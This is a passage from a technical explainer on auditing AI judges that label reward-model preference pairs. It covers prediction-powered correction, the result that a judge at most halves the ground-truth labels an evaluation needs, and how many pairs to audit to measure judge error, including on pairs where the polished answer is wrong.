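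Nobody can choose which pairs to correct so precisely without knowing the answers in advance. The obvious signal is the judge's confidence, which picks out close calls but misses mistakes the judge is sure about. Disagreement between judges reveals mistakes they don't share. The Skywork-Reward-V2 team used errors on human-labelled pairs to find similar unlabelled pairs, which can uncover a systematic error if the similarity measure reflects the error's cause. Liu, Shi and Sun report that many systems still use some human supervision to maintain quality, and cite work by Xu and colleagues on targeted human feedback.

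Pairs chosen for their difficulty are a skewed sample of the pairs the judge compares, so a developer who also wants to use their labels to estimate the judge's error rate has to correct for the selection. If people check hard pairs at five times the rate of easy ones, each hard pair should count for a fifth as much as an easy one. Dorner and colleagues raise a related objection to judges that abstain when they are unsure, since abstaining more often on one model's answers can bias that model's score.

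### Why a judge at most halves the labels an evaluation needs

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many ground-truth labels a judge can save when the aim is to measure a model's performance. They assume that each answer has a true score of 1 or 0, that the judge also gives 1 or 0, and that a random sample of answers has both scores. The basic estimate is

average judge score on the unaudited answers + average of (true score − judge score) on the audited ones.

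This is a form of prediction-powered inference, the same idea that Xia and colleagues adapted for training. The estimate is correct on average however biased the judge is, but the correction adds noise of its own, so the best version gives it less weight when the judge is unreliable. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, free judge scores are worth at most as much as multiplying the number of true labels by

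1 / (1 − ρ²).

No other unbiased method can do better if it samples at random and doesn't model how the judge's errors depend on the prompt. The main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The factor is therefore at most two, even with unlimited judge scores.

The reason is that a good model has few failures, and such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model has failures. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge is right about 900 of the answers. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 failures and wrongly rejects 100 correct answers. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and the factor is 1.8. In a worse case, the judge passes every answer. It is still right about 900 of them, but its scores give no information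 about which answers failed.

Agreement alone therefore shows little about a judge's value. Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 10 points, so without further assumptions it can reliably rank only models more than 20 points apart. If each question has only two possible answers and every candidate answers correctly whenever the judge would, uncorrected judge scores reverse the ranking, because the judge marks a model down each time it avoids one of the judge's mistakes. A reward model trained on correct labels would lose points in the same way if tested on the judge's labels.

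In experiments with general-knowledge questions and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two, often well below, except when the strongest judges of 2024 evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give probabilities raised the factor, which then slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model about 5% less accurate than itself. The theoretical cap rises to four for a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model. A judge could make that few mistakes where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

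The theorem is about estimating one average, so it doesn't imply that AI labels can replace at most half of the true labels used to train a reward model. In training, the model can average out random errors without any true labels.

The limit does apply to testing a reward model. When a pair has only two possible verdicts, the judge's label scores the reward model correctly if and only if the judge is right. A judge that is no more accurate than the reward model can therefore at most halve the number of ground-truth pairs needed for the test. This includes the most interesting case for the ceiling claim, in which the reward model has become more accurate than the judge that labelled its data.

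### How many pairs to audit

To measure a judge's error rate e to within a margin m at 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / m²

randomly chosen pairs with trusted labels. For an error rate of 20% and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0009, or 683 pairs. The number hardly depends on whether the judge has labelled ten thousand pairs or ten million.

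The overall error rate doesn't show the judge's accuracy on conflict cases, the pairs in which the polished answer is wrong. Suppose that accuracy is 40%. If 20% of all pairs are conflict cases, an audit of 683 pairs will include about 137 of them, and the margin of error will be about 8 points. If only 5% are conflict cases, the audit will include about 34, and the margin will grow to about 16 points, too wide to show whether the judge's accuracy on them is above or below 50%.

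Measuring 40% accuracy to within 3 points would take about 1,025 conflict cases. If a fifth of pairs are conflicts, finding that many by random sampling would mean auditing more than 5,000 pairs. The developer seldom needs that much precision, because the main concern is whether the judge is usually right or usually wrong on these pairs. If the judge's true accuracy is 40%, an audit of a separate sample of about 200 conflict cases would show that it is below 50% roughly four times out of five.

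Where a checker exists, the developer can use it to search a large pool for pairs in which the polished answer is wrong. On open-ended tasks, the developer can plant a serious fault in the polished answer, or have people review pairs in which the judge chose the more polished one. Planted pairs test only the faults that somebody thought to plant, so even a small sample of reviewed pairs is useful. Neither sample gives the overall error rate by itself. If the judge is wrong on 60% of conflict cases and 10% of the rest, and conflicts make up a fifth of the data, the overall rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%.
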